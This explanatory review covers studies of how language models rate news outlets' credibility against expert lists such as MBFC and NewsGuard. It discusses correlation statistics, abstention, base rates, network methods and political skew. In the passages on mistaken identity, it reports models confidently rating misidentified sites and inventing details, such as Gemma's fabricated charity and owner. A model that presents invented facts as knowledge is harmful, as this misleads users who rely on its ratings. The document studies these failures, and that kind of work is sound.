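If ratings contain random error, the correlation between two sets of them will be lower than the correlation between the qualities they are meant to measure. The psychologist Charles Spearman, after whom ρ is named, published a correction for this in 1904:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Reliability here means the share of the variation in a set of ratings that reflects real differences between outlets rather than error. It runs from 0 to 1. One way to estimate it is to have a second, equally good team rate the same outlets by the same rules, then correlate the two sets of ratings.

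Suppose an expert list has a reliability of 0.70, a model's ratings have a reliability of 0.95, and the observed correlation is 0.50. The correlation corrected for unreliability is 0.50 divided by the square root of 0.70 × 0.95, or 0.50 / 0.82, which is about 0.61. The 0.82 is also the highest expected correlation between the model and this list, even if the model were right about every outlet apart from its own small random error.

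The 0.70 is only an illustration. The nearest published figure comes from *Public Service Algorithm* (2025), in which people scored news articles on editorial criteria. Their reliability was lowest, at 0.747, when they judged how forward-looking an article was. Using 0.747 as the expert list's reliability gives a corrected correlation of 0.59. However, those raters scored articles rather than outlets, and how forward-looking an article is has little to do with its accuracy.

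Another option is to treat the agreement between two expert lists as the reliability of either one. The corrected correlation is 0.91 using the lowest agreement between lists (0.32) and 0.54 using the highest (0.90). A researcher could therefore describe the same result as near-perfect or mediocre, depending on which pair of lists they used to estimate reliability.

The formula also assumes that the model's errors are independent of the experts' errors, which is doubtful here. If NewsGuard misjudges an outlet and a model has learned from text that repeats NewsGuard's verdict, both ratings are wrong in the same way. The shared error raises the observed correlation, and the correction then raises it further.

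Some disagreement between experts is systematic. MBFC and the fact-checkers may differ on Common Dreams because they were judging different things, and they would probably differ in the same way if they rated it again. Treating that kind of difference as noise makes the model's performance look better than it is.

With the same assumed reliabilities, the correction raises Mixtral's correlation on the 27 well-known American outlets from 0.84 to 1.03, but a true correlation can't exceed 1. This could be chance, since the sample is small. If not, either MBFC is more reliable than 0.70 on well-known outlets or the models share some of its errors. The formula is also only approximate for rank correlations, because Spearman derived it for ordinary ones.

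### How stable are a model's answers?

A reliability of 0.95 for the model is easier to defend, because models usually give the same answer when asked again. Wenzel Neves and colleagues measured consistency as the share of repeated answers that match the most common one, and found values from 0.87 to 0.98.

Consistency counts a change from "High" to "Low" the same as a change to the next label, so it differs from reliability. But if most of the inconsistent answers are only one level off, the two measures have about the same value for outlets as varied as the 27 American ones.

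The choice of model affected consistency more than the prompt's wording or language did. Llama was somewhat more consistent in German, and the other two models in English. Asking a model to "rate" an outlet sometimes gave more consistent answers than asking for its "opinion", but the difference was negligible.

Refusals varied more. Llama always gave a label, while GPT-OSS gave a usable one for 93.6% of English requests and 89.0% of German ones. In five cases, GPT-OSS refused all ten repeats.

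This consistency means that random variation in the answers is too small to explain most of the disagreement with experts. It doesn't show that the answers are right, since a model that gave the same wrong label every time would have a consistency of 1.

### Why one study finds 0.50 and another more than 0.80

Eldifrawi and colleagues (2026) cite a correlation of nearly 0.50 as evidence that language models agree only moderately with experts. Wenzel Neves and colleagues report much higher correlations, and several differences between the two studies could explain why.

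Better models do not explain the higher correlations in the smaller study. Llama 3.1 70B had a ρ of 0.51 on the 3,077 outlets, while Llama 3.3 70B, an updated model of the same size, had a ρ of 0.81 on the 27 outlets. Mixtral, the oldest of the three models in the smaller study, had the highest correlation there.

Averaging explains little of the gap between the smaller study's correlation of 0.82 and the larger study's 0.50. The smaller study averaged 40 answers per outlet, while the larger one used a single answer. Averaging removes random error, but single answers contain little of it. If they had a reliability of 0.87, removing all the error would raise a correlation of 0.50 to only 0.54. Raising it to 0.82 would require single answers to have a reliability of about 0.37, which doesn't fit with models that give the same answer at least 87% of the time.

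The aggregate list is a more plausible explanation, because many of its values are estimates. The five sources behind the public version supply a total of 9,714 ratings for 11,520 outlets. Beyond their absence from the Iffy blacklist, at least 1,806 outlets therefore have no rating from any of the five. If the estimates are poor, they would lower the correlation for any model, however good.

*Large language models can rate news outlet credibility* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) compared one set of ChatGPT's ratings with three expert lists. The correlation was 0.54 with the aggregate list, 0.51 with NewsGuard on 5,441 outlets, and 0.60 with MBFC's factual-reporting labels on 3,338 outlets. The NewsGuard and MBFC lists contain no estimated values, but ChatGPT's correlations with them were still well below 0.80. Estimation may therefore lower the correlation a little, but it can't account for most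 of the gap.

The same comparison limits how much the choice of scale can explain. ChatGPT's correlation was 0.06 higher with MBFC than with the aggregate list, and part of that difference may be due to the change of outlets. MBFC's scale is also coarse, which tends to lower correlations. It rates nine of the 27 American outlets "High" and ten "Mostly Factual". Because MBFC gives many outlets the same rating, a model that ranked the outlets perfectly without any ties would have a ρ of about 0.95.

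The ChatGPT test doesn't cover one difference between the prompts. Wenzel Neves and colleagues gave the models MBFC's own labels to choose from, whereas Yang and Menczer asked for "credibility" on a scale from 0 to 1. Naming the quality that MBFC rates could have raised agreement, but neither study tested both prompts on the same outlets.

The most likely explanation is therefore that the outlets themselves are all well known and much written about. Yang and Menczer's results are some evidence against this, since they saw no clear link between an outlet's popularity and how closely the models agreed with experts about it. But they measured popularity by web traffic, and a site can have many visitors without anyone writing much about its accuracy. The 27 outlets are also an extreme group, so a trend across thousands of sites could easily fail to apply to them.

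Yang and Menczer published ChatGPT's ratings from the 2023 test, so anyone could check whether the choice of outlets produces most of the gap by calculating the correlation for the famous outlets alone. A correlation near 0.80 would confirm that it does.

People also find well-known outlets easier to rate. The Americans in YouGov's survey were not experts, but their average trust in the 27 outlets correlated at 0.70 with MBFC's ratings. The models' correlations of 0.80 to 0.84 are higher, but not by a wide margin for so few outlets. On a set like this, a model's agreement should count as high only if it is clearly above the roughly 0.70 that a researcher could get from an opinion poll.

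In very small sets, a single outlet can also change the result. If a model orders eight outlets correctly except that it puts the worst one fifth, ρ falls from 1 to 0.86. In *Brand-as-Memory*, which used eight brands, the model's largest error was on the Daily Mail, which MBFC rates low and the model treated as mildly credible. Among 3,000 outlets, one such error would not visibly change ρ.

### How a moderate correlation can hide a failure in the middle

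A correlation of 0.5 or 0.6 could mean that a model is moderately good on all outlets, or that it is excellent on some and useless on others.

Take ten outlets that experts rank from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). A model gets the top two and the bottom two exactly right but reverses the order of the six in between. The expert's third becomes the model's eighth, the fourth becomes seventh, and so on. The differences in rank for those six are 5, 3, 1, 1, 3 and 5, so Σd² = 70 and

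ρ = 1 − (6 × 70) / (10 × 99) = 0.58

This correlation is slightly higher than GPT-4o's 0.55 on the 3,077 outlets. But ρ is 1 for the four extreme outlets and −1 for the middle six, so a user deciding between the middle outlets would do better to reverse the model's ranking.

If the ten outlets are divided into a better half and a worse half, the model and the experts agree only on the four outlets at the extremes. That is 40% agreement, which is worse than tossing a coin. If only the bottom two count as unreliable, the same ratings give 100% agreement. Someone could safely use this model to block obvious hoax sites, but not to choose between ordinary newspapers.

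Real models do far better than this on outlets in the middle of the scale, but their results follow a similar pattern. Loru and colleagues found that models agreed closely with MBFC on outlets of High and Low credibility but were divided over the Medium ones.

The same ratings can therefore look good or moderate, depending on the statistic. In the 2023 test, Yang and Menczer also reported the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen reliable outlet gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen unreliable one. Guessing would give 0.5. ChatGPT's AUC was 0.89 against both NewsGuard and MBFC, though the same ratings had correlations of 0.51 and 0.60. The figures differ because ρ counts every pair of outlets, while AUC only compares reliable outlets with unreliable ones and so isn't lowered when two reliable outlets are in the wrong order.

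In the ten-outlet example, AUC is 1 if the line falls above the bottom two outlets and 0.64 if it falls in the middle. A reader who sees a high AUC should check where the researchers drew the line and how many outlets are close to it.

### When most outlets are reliable

The mix of outlets also determines how far a user can trust a model's verdict. The model from the earlier example has GPT-4o mini's false-alarm rate of 32% and catches 95% of unreliable outlets. The table shows how it would do on different mixes, starting with the one that Loru and colleagues used.

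| Outlets that are reliable | Rejections that are wrong | Acceptances that are wrong | Agreement beyond chance (Cohen's κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 27% | 6% | 0.62 |
| 90% | 75% | 0.8% | 0.28 |
| 99% | 97% | 0.07% | 0.04 |

When 90% of outlets are reliable, the model recognises each kind of outlet exactly as well as it did on the balanced sample, but three in four of the outlets it rejects are reliable (288 of 383 in a sample of 1,000). Its overall accuracy is 71%, while accepting every outlet would give 90%.

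The outlets the model accepts are more likely to be reliable when unreliable outlets are rarer. When 90% of outlets are reliable, only five of the 617 it accepts are unreliable. A search engine with plenty of sources to choose from could reasonably use such a model to pick them, because it could do without some of the good ones. The model would be a poor basis for publicly labeling outlets as unreliable.

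Researchers often build test sets with a far larger share of bad outlets than a typical reader would come across. Eldifrawi and colleagues, for example, chose 100 outlets each of low, medium and high credibility. This makes sense because a test with only a handful of bad outlets would reveal little about how well a model finds them. But accuracy, F1 and κ from such a set do not apply to a different mix of outlets.

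In the 2023 test of ChatGPT, its AUC was the same against NewsGuard and MBFC, but with a cut-off of 0.5 its F1 was 0.73 against NewsGuard and 0.63 against MBFC. This is probably because a smaller share of outlets counted as unreliable under MBFC (its two lowest levels) than under NewsGuard (scores below 60).

The false-alarm and miss rates are more useful to someone who knows what share of the outlets they will face are reliable, because they can work out how many of a model's rejections will be correct. If 90% of outlets are reliable and a model catches 95% of the unreliable ones, its false-alarm rate must be below about 11%, a third of GPT-4o mini's rate, for most of its rejections to be correct.

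## How do models rate outlets that few people have heard of?

When a language model has little information about an outlet, it can either decline to rate it or guess. Larger models decline more often than smaller ones, which guess more and make more mistakes. Published figures for agreement with experts therefore mostly describe outlets the models have information about. They are a poor guide to how a model would rate a small local paper or a site that opened last month.

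### Which outlets do models decline to rate?

Yang and Menczer sorted the 7,523 outlets by web traffic and divided them into ten groups of about 750 to see when their nine models returned −1, the answer for an unknown website. Every model rated a smaller share of the outlets in the less popular groups.

Meta's Llama models rated more outlets than the OpenAI and Google models did. Within each developer's family, larger models abstained from rating outlets more often. Prama and Islam's *Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh* reports the same difference between large and small models, but it covers only Bangladesh's 20 most popular outlets.

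Only 3,077 of the 7,523 outlets (40.9%) received ratings from all nine models. The main comparison with experts excludes the other 4,446, each of which at least one model didn't recognize. A typical model rated many more than 3,077 outlets, since a single abstention was enough to exclude one.

The models may never have been asked to rate the most obscure outlets. Yang and Menczer used a popularity ranking to remove closed sites from the aggregate list. This excluded 3,997 sites, some of which may have been open but had very few visitors.

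### Mistaken identity

A model may rate an outlet without correctly identifying it. Yang and Menczer manually checked 200 randomly chosen outlets and counted two kinds of unambiguous error. The model either misidentified the website as another organisation's or failed to identify it but rated it anyway.

In one example, all six models that rated aldf.com, which belongs to the American Lyme Disease Foundation, mistook it for another organisation's site. Five took it for the site of the Animal Legal Defense Fund, whose address is aldf.org. Of these, GPT-4o mini and the three Llama models rated it 0.8, and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave it a perfect 1 and called it "ALDF.org" in its explanation. The sixth model, o1-mini, described an "American Lebanese Democratic Federation" and gave it 0.7. GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash returned −1 instead of a rating.

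Yang and Menczer published the error rates only as a bar chart, with an axis that runs to 30%. OpenAI's models, apart from o1-mini, generally made fewer errors than the Llama and Gemini models, and smaller models made more errors than larger ones from the same developer.

These error rates are shares of all 200 outlets, including those a model declined to rate, so they understate how often its ratings are wrong. For example, a model that rated 120 outlets and made 20 errors would have an error rate of 10%, but one in six of its ratings would be based on a mistake. The rates also leave out cases where a model identified the outlet correctly but misjudged it.

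In one example, Eldifrawi and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 and Google's Gemma 3 about gooddaytemple.com, a site too new to be in the models' training data. MBFC rates the site as Low credibility. Llama also rated it low, but only because it could find no information about it. Gemma gave it a medium rating and described a charity in Temple City, California, with a four-star rating from Charity Navigator. Eldifrawi and colleagues say Gemma invented the charity.

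Gemma also rated quantisophy.com high, citing an invented owner with a doctorate in physics and a career in banking. MBFC rates that site Low too. These cases show that a detailed explanation is no evidence that a model knows the outlet, but they were hand-picked, so they don't show how often models invent such details. Llama's rating of gooddaytemple.com would count as correct in any comparison with MBFC, but Llama might have given a reliable new outlet the same rating for the same reason.

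### Why accuracy doesn't seem to fall with popularity

The correlations between models' and experts' ratings showed no clear trend from the most popular to the least popular of Yang and Menczer's ten groups of outlets.

A selection effect probably explains part of this. The correlation includes only outlets for which the model gave a rating. Suppose a model rates 740 of the 750 most popular outlets and 300 of the 750 least popular. Those 300 are probably the ones people have written about, perhaps in a Wikipedia article or in coverage of a scandal. The model may rank them as well as it ranks famous outlets, but we still wouldn't know how well it would rank the other 450.

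Selection may not be the whole explanation, though. If it were hiding a steep fall in accuracy, models that rarely abstain should show that fall. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model in the family that abstained least, had a correlation of 0.45 on the shared outlets and 0.44 on all the outlets it rated. GPT-4o had a higher correlation on its full set (0.62) than on the shared one (0.55), even though the full set includes outlets that at least one other model didn't recognise.

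One possible reason for the higher correlation among less familiar outlets is that they vary more in quality. A hoax site and a decent regional paper are easier to rank correctly than two decent regional papers, so a wider spread raises the correlation even if the model's judgment is no better. Models can also pick up clues from an outlet's web address. Nobody seems to have tested either explanation.

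Mujahid and colleagues found that their best classifiers made more errors on less popular outlets, both for factual reporting and for political leaning. They plotted correct and incorrect labels for the outlets in their test set that had an Alexa rank, a measure of web traffic that Amazon has since discontinued.

Mujahid and colleagues trained classifiers on GPT-3.5's answers. These classifiers always produce a label, so unfamiliar outlets stay in the results, and they seem to make more errors on outlets with little traffic. This fits the idea that Yang and Menczer's figures understate the problem because models can decline to rate an outlet. The evidence is weak, however, because Mujahid and colleagues show the pattern only as a scatter plot, without error rates. If low-traffic outlets more often have mixed or low factual ratings, which the classifier handles worse, that could explain some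 of the pattern for factual reporting, rather than obscurity itself.

### Is a guess better than no rating?

Whether abstaining raises or lowers a model's score depends on how researchers count abstentions. Suppose two models have the same information about 1,000 outlets. Both recognise 600 of them and label 85% of those correctly. One model abstains on the other 400, while the second guesses and gets 60% of them right.

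| | Abstains on 400 | Guesses on 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Outlets rated | 600 | 1,000 |
| Correct | 510 | 750 |
| Wrong | 90 | 250 |
| Accuracy on rated outlets | 85% | 75% |
| Correct ratings as a share of all outlets | 51% | 75% |

The cautious model would be ten points ahead if a study measured accuracy only on the outlets each model rated, but 24 points behind if the study counted abstentions as failures. Neither figure is much use without the coverage, the share of outlets the model rated.

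Guessing on the 400 unknown outlets adds 240 correct labels and 160 wrong ones. Since 40% of the guesses are wrong, guessing is better than leaving the outlets unlabeled only if a wrong label does less than 2.5 times as much harm as a missing one. That error rate might be acceptable to a researcher estimating how much traffic goes to unreliable sites, but probably not for a browser extension that puts public warnings on websites, especially if a human rater could label the unknown outlets instead.

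The 60% may not reflect any knowledge. If 60% of the unfamiliar outlets are reliable, a model could reach that figure by calling all of them reliable.

When a model abstains by answering −1, the answer is only useful if the software receiving it treats it as missing information. A program that reads −1 as a very low score would lower the rating of every small outlet the model doesn't rate, and one that ignores it might let every unknown site through. The same issue arises with sites that aren't listed in *CRED-1* (2026), a dataset of sites with known credibility problems. Its documentation classes them as unknown rather than reliable.

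Search engines can't always avoid unknown outlets, because on some topics few established publishers have written anything and most results come from obscure sites. Yang and Menczer's warning about amplifying bad sources applies especially to these topics, because the model may have no information about the sites it has to summarise.

### What page text and web search add

When a model doesn't have enough information about an outlet, the outlet's articles can be used to rate it. Eldifrawi and colleagues' article-based system does this without being given the outlet's name. For each article, Llama 3.3 uses evidence from a Google search to judge whether the content is accurate. It also judges whether the content is politically biased or uses propaganda techniques, and whether the headline is deceptive. A decision tree, which is a series of yes/no rules learned from examples, turns the results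 into a rating of low, medium or high credibility.

The test covered 60 outlets, 20 at each of MBFC's three credibility levels. Half were sites launched after Llama 3.3's release in December 2024, and half were established outlets represented only by articles published after that release. The system matched MBFC on 55 of the 60, or 92%, though with so few outlets the 95% confidence interval runs from about 82% to 96%. GPT-5.5, relying on its own knowledge of the outlets, matched MBFC on 55.7%, where guessing would give 33%. This is one of the few published comparisons between 2026 models and expert lists.

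The result for GPT-5.5 is hard to interpret because it combines the new and established outlets. If the model had guessed on the 30 new sites, it would have needed about 78% on the established ones to reach that average. Some of the new sites may have been in GPT-5.5's training data, since they were chosen for being new to Llama 3.3.

The comparison also exaggerates how much article text helps. The decision tree had learned from MBFC's ratings of the other outlets in the dataset, about 240, while GPT-5.5 had no such examples. When Eldifrawi and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 up to five articles per outlet on their full set of 300, it reached only 58.9%, while their own system averaged 88.4%. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from the search evidence, the separate checks and the training on MBFC's labels, not from the article text. The study doesn't measure how much each contributes.

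The system needs a reasonable number of articles from an outlet to rate it accurately. In one round of testing, it made 11 errors, all on outlets with fewer than eight articles. It rated Fox News, which MBFC rates Low, as highly credible because the dataset's only Fox article happened to be neutral and accurate. Researchers may struggle to collect enough text for small outlets. *A Multi-View Media Profiling Suite* (2026) notes that many outlets in an earlier set of fewer than 900 had no usable articles or Wikipedia entry.

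Web search could also tell a model what other people have written about an outlet. Schlichtkrull's *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning* (2024) proposes that models write a short profile of a source, covering its leanings and signs of its trustworthiness, instead of giving only a score. Its dataset contains 6,709 such profiles from MBFC as examples. A reader can tell from a profile, but not from a score, whether the model found the right organisation.

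A model with a search tool may not use it. Loru and colleagues built agents that could read an outlet's pages and search the web before judging it. The Gemini agent searched the web when judging 23% of outlets, and the GPT agent did so for 20%. Even if a model does search, it may find nothing about a site that opened last month except what the site's owners have written about themselves.

### Judging an outlet by its links and its audience

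Another approach is to look at which websites link to an outlet and who shares it. Unreliable sites tend to link to each other, and people who share one often share others. A program can use these connections to rate an outlet that no expert has reviewed, without reading any of its articles.

In *Bridging Social Media and Search Engines*, Williams, Carragher and Carley (2024) found the ten websites that linked most to each of 11,327 outlets from the aggregate list. They added data on which Twitter users had shared the outlets in posts about COVID-19. They then trained a graph neural network, a model that classifies each site partly from the features of the sites and users connected to it, to separate the bottom 40% of outlets from the rest.

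The accuracies mentioned earlier, 0.819 for this system and 0.782 for ChatGPT, come from outlets that were not in the network's training data. That test probably covered about 730 outlets, so the system rated around 27 more of them correctly than ChatGPT did. This is a modest advantage over GPT-3.5, which is now well out of date, and it doesn't show that networks would beat a current model.

The comparison also included only outlets that ChatGPT had rated, all of which had enough traffic to appear in the popularity ranking. Across all the test outlets, the network's average accuracy was lower, at 0.787. The outlets that ChatGPT could rate therefore seem to have been easier for the network too, probably because well-known sites have more links.

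Network data also leaves out many outlets. Only 2,475 of the 11,327 outlets remained in the Twitter data after cleaning, which may be why adding Twitter raised average accuracy by less than one percentage point over an earlier system that used links alone.

Links can still reveal unreliable sites that hardly anyone has heard of. Williams and colleagues had two researchers check the 20 unrated websites that the network was most confident were unreliable, and they agreed that 18 were. The network's top 25 included six sites that sell dubious medical products, share a page template and an internet address, and link heavily to one another. None of the six appeared in the Twitter data, and a language model is unlikely to have read much about them. Links can also mislead, because fact-checkers link to the sites they debunk.

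*Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection*, a newer study from August 2026, sorts outlets into unreliable, questionable and reliable. Its network connects outlets that appear in the same Telegram chats more often than expected by chance. The table shows the accuracy of the best models on 1,222 outlets.

| Information about each outlet | Without the network | With the network |
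|---|---|---|
| Text of its articles | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| How its links spread on Telegram | 0.47 | 0.53 |

The network helped in both cases, by six to eight points. But the accuracy is low, since labeling every outlet "questionable" would score 0.45. Even with both text and network, the model found only 101 of the 171 unreliable outlets. No language model rated the same outlets in this study, and its three categories make the task harder than the one Williams and colleagues set, so these figures can't show which method is better. The researchers had to drop 310 of their 4,884 training outlets from the network because those outlets had no connections beyond what chance would produce.

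A larger map of the web would reduce such gaps. In *CrediBench*, Kondrup, Yang and colleagues (2025) assembled monthly snapshots of more than 40 million websites, with their text and over a billion links. Models that used both the text and the links predicted the aggregate list's scores with an average error of 0.107 on a 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.162 for earlier methods. Kondrup and colleagues also report 85% accuracy at separating credible sites from others, but most of the labels in that test come from phishing datasets, so the result is weak evidence of accuracy on news sites.

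### Imitation newspapers and lookalike addresses

Some obscure sites are designed to be mistaken for better-known outlets. "Pink slime" sites imitate local newspapers and fill their pages with automated or partisan stories. Others copy a well-known outlet's web address with a small change, such as "rn" in place of "m". A model that rates outlets by name alone could overrate both kinds, because their names resemble those of local papers or reputable publishers.

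The main comparisons with expert lists don't report separate results for sites with lookalike addresses. Research on these addresses comes mostly from computer security. For example, *Training Large Language Models for Advanced Typosquatting Detection* (2025) describes how to train a model on thousands of real addresses paired with altered versions to learn the typical alterations. This training could help a model notice a fake address, but rating a news outlet is a different task.

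The closest evidence on news ratings is the aldf.com case, which involved no attempt to deceive. Five of nine models gave the site the reputation of an organisation whose address differs only in its ending. A site that deliberately imitates a newspaper's address might benefit from the same confusion. Researchers could easily test this by asking models to rate real outlets and slightly altered versions of their addresses, then checking how often the altered version gets the original's rating and how often the model returns −1.

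## Do models mark down right-leaning outlets?

Most models from 2024 and 2025 rated right-leaning outlets lower, relative to expert ratings, than left-leaning ones. The size and cause of the difference are unclear. The models could lean left, but they could also produce this pattern for other reasons, such as spreading their ratings more widely than experts do.

Experts rate left-leaning outlets higher on average, so a model that matched their ratings exactly would also rate right-leaning outlets lower. A model's ratings alone therefore can't show whether it treats the two sides differently. A better measure is the rating gap, which is the model's rating minus the expert rating for the same outlet. A positive gap means that the model rates the outlet higher than the experts do.

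### The rating gap on 2,683 outlets

Yang and Menczer classified outlets as left- or right-leaning by who shares them. They used scores from Ronald Robertson and colleagues, who had matched more than half a million Twitter accounts with US voter registration records and scored each outlet from −1 (shared only by Democrats) to +1 (shared only by Republicans). Yang and Menczer had both this score and an expert rating for 2,683 outlets, and counted those below zero as left-leaning and those above zero as right-leaning. Moving the dividing line to 0.058, as another study had suggested, gave similar results.

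The score describes an outlet's audience, so a newspaper with neutral coverage could count as right-leaning if most of the people who share it are Republicans. An outlet that scores just above zero also counts the same as Breitbart. If models mark down only strongly right-wing outlets, an average over everything above zero would understate the effect.

With the ordinary prompt, seven of the nine models had a significantly higher average gap for left-leaning outlets than for right-leaning ones. GPT-4 Turbo and o1-mini showed no significant difference. According to the paper's abstract, all nine models have a liberal bias, but its results section lists these two as exceptions.

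Yang and Menczer mostly report the results as t-statistics, which divide the difference between two averages by its uncertainty. This statistic grows with the number of outlets, so a large value doesn't necessarily mean a large difference. If there were 1,340 outlets on each side and the gaps had a standard deviation of 0.2, a difference of only 0.015 on the 0-to-1 scale would be statistically significant. The published results are therefore better evidence of the direction of the difference than of its size.

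### Asking a model to answer as a Democrat or a Republican

Yang and Menczer also added a sentence to the prompt telling the model that it identified as a Democrat, a Republican or an Independent. The Republican role made all nine models favour right-leaning outlets. The Democratic role made every model except o1-mini favour left-leaning ones. With the Independent role, five models showed no significant difference and four still favoured left-leaning outlets, though less than they did as Democrats.

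When the models were given no role, their ratings were most similar to the ones they gave as Independents, followed by Democrats and then Republicans. Every model's ratings also agreed with the experts' more when it was given the Independent role than when it was given no role. Adding a sentence to the prompt that assigns this role could therefore bring ratings slightly closer to the expert lists.

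Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had found that ordinary people's ratings of news sources differ by political side, but that the two sides' combined ratings agree well with experts' ratings. Yang and Menczer tried the same approach with models, averaging the ratings each model gave in different political roles. If experts rate an outlet 0.6, and a model gives it 0.4 as a Democrat and 0.75 as a Republican, the average of 0.575 is closer to the experts' rating than either score.

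Averages across roles were usually more accurate than either partisan role alone. The average of all three roles was the most accurate for four models, and the Independent role alone was the most accurate for another four. These two options differed only marginally, so there is little reason to ask a model for ratings in all three roles.

Political bias seems to explain only a small part of the disagreement with experts. Yang and Menczer compared bias with accuracy across all combinations of model and role. Stronger bias went with lower accuracy among combinations that favoured the right (ρ = −0.67, p = 0.02), but the relationship was weak and not significant among those that favoured the left (p = 0.38). Even ratings without a significant political difference agreed only moderately with experts.

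Models can imitate partisan judgments when assigned a partisan role, so a chatbot that knows a user is a Republican might rate the same outlets differently for that user. Yang and Menczer warn that such tailoring could reinforce echo chambers, but they tested explicit instructions, not personal details that a chatbot picks up in conversation.

### More rejections of reliable right-leaning outlets

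Loru and colleagues used a different method, different outlets and partly different models, and found a difference in the same direction. NewsGuard labels outlets by political orientation as well as reliability, so the researchers could sort their outlets into six groups, such as reliable outlets on the right and unreliable ones on the left. Because the smallest group had 40 outlets, they drew 40 at random from each group and calculated how often the models disagreed with NewsGuard. They repeated this 10,000 times and averaged the results for each group.

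The models rated reliable outlets as unreliable more often when the outlets leaned right than when they were centrist or left-leaning. They also tended to overestimate the reliability of centrist and left-leaning outlets. Both errors put right-leaning outlets at a disadvantage.

Repeating the draw 10,000 times gives a stable average, but it adds no information about outlets outside the dataset. If a model rejects 30% of a group of 40 outlets, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points. Loru and colleagues give the rates in a chart but not in the text.

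Comparing outlets with the same NewsGuard label is fairer than comparing all left-leaning outlets with all right-leaning ones, but the "reliable" label covers every score from 60 to 100. Suppose a model in effect rejects every outlet that NewsGuard scores below 75, and that 30% of reliable right-leaning outlets but only 10% of reliable left-leaning ones score between 60 and 74. The model would then reject three times the share of reliable right-leaning outlets without taking politics into account. Comparing outlets with similar scores would rule out this explanation.

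Loru and colleagues don't think the models have partisan preferences. They suggest that extremist language and misinformation often appear together in training data, so a model may wrongly rate a legitimate right-leaning site as unreliable if the site uses similar language. The keywords the models gave for their verdicts fit this idea. Either cause would put a publisher at the same disadvantage, but the remedy might differ. If the wording on the page causes the problem, the problem should shrink when the model is given only the site's address.

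Loru and colleagues stated in an earlier preprint that the models rejected right-leaning outlets more often even without any page content. That would suggest both the outlets' reputations and their language affect the ratings. The statement is weak evidence, though, because the final version leaves it out.

### Which Americans agree with the models?

Wenzel Neves and colleagues also compared their three models with the YouGov survey, in which 2,211 American adults said in May 2025 how trustworthy they found various news sources, with results published by party. The models rated the 27 American outlets on the survey's scale. The table shows the rank correlations between the models' ratings and each party group's trust. The last row compares each group's trust with MBFC's factual-reporting labels.

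| Rater | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.43 | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.36 | −0.05 | −0.24 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.44 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| MBFC | 0.72 | 0.77 | −0.47 |

The models' ratings agreed moderately with Democrats' trust in outlets and hardly at all with Republicans'. MBFC's labels agreed strongly with Democrats' trust and tended to correlate negatively with Republicans'. Wenzel Neves and colleagues suggest that models may seem to lean left because their ratings follow those of experts, whose judgments are closer to Democrats'.

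The table doesn't fully support this. MBFC agreed slightly more with Independents than with Democrats, while the models showed almost no agreement with Independents. If the models simply followed MBFC, they should have agreed with both groups about equally.

The models' answers to the two questions also don't fit together well. When asked to use MBFC's own labels, the models had correlations of 0.80 to 0.84 with MBFC. MBFC's correlation with Independents was 0.77. If A and B correlate at r, and B and C at s, the correlation between A and C can't be lower than

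rs − √((1 − r²)(1 − s²))

For these figures, that minimum is at least 0.24 for each model, but the values in the table are 0.14 or less. The models must therefore have ranked the outlets differently when asked about trustworthiness than when asked about factual reporting. The comparison with party groups provides little evidence about the ratings that matched MBFC so closely.

Chance could also explain much of this, because there are only 27 outlets. The 95% confidence interval for Mixtral's correlation of 0.43 with Democrats runs from about 0.04 to 0.71, and the interval for Llama's −0.24 with Republicans runs from about −0.58 to 0.18. The researchers used a strict significance threshold because they made several comparisons. With 27 outlets, a correlation must reach roughly 0.47 in either direction to meet it. MBFC's −0.47 with Republicans falls just short, and none of the models' correlations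 with a party group meets the threshold, although the published table marks several as significant.

The choice of outlets causes a more basic problem. This is how MBFC labels them:

| MBFC's bias label | High or Very High factual reporting | Mostly Factual | Mixed or Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or Left-Center | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Least Biased | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Right or Right-Center | 0 | 4 | 6 |

MBFC doesn't rate any of the ten right-leaning outlets High for factual reporting. A rule that ignored accuracy and simply gave those ten outlets one score and the other 17 a higher one would have a correlation of 0.69 with MBFC's factual ratings. The models did better than that, but we can't tell from this set of outlets how much of their agreement with MBFC comes from recognising good reporting and how much from recognising political leaning.

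Democrats and Republicans mostly agree about which outlets lean left and which lean right, but they disagree more about which ones to trust. In separate surveys by AllSides, people read articles without knowing which outlet had published them and rated the outlet's political leaning. MBFC's bias labels correlated at 0.86 with Democrats' ratings and 0.75 with Republicans'.

### Four explanations

At least four explanations could account for lower model ratings of right-leaning outlets:

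- The model leans left, so it underrates right-leaning outlets or overrates left-leaning ones.
- The model follows experts who lean left.
- The right-leaning outlets in the sample are less accurate, and both the model and the experts recognise this.
- The model stretches the scale, giving higher ratings than experts to good outlets and lower ratings to bad ones.

Several could be true at once, but they predict different results.

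| Explanation | Average rating gap | Outlets with the same expert rating |
|---|---|---|
| The model leans left | Favours the left | Model rates right-leaning ones lower |
| The model follows left-leaning experts | Same on both sides | No difference |
| Right-leaning outlets are less accurate | Same on both sides | No difference |
| The model stretches the scale | Favours the side experts rate higher | No difference |

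A made-up example shows how stretching works. Suppose a model's rating is always 1.3 times the expert rating minus 0.2. An outlet that experts rate 0.8 gets 1.04 − 0.2 = 0.84, a gain of 0.04. One that they rate 0.4 gets 0.52 − 0.2 = 0.32, a loss of 0.08. The formula doesn't include political leaning, but if most left-leaning outlets are near 0.8 and most right-leaning ones near 0.4, the model's ratings will favour the left by about 0.12 on average, relative to the experts' ratings.

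Comparing outlets with the same expert rating removes this effect. In the example, a left-leaning outlet and a right-leaning outlet that experts both rate 0.4 would each get 0.32. If a model still rated the right-leaning outlet lower, stretching couldn't be the reason.

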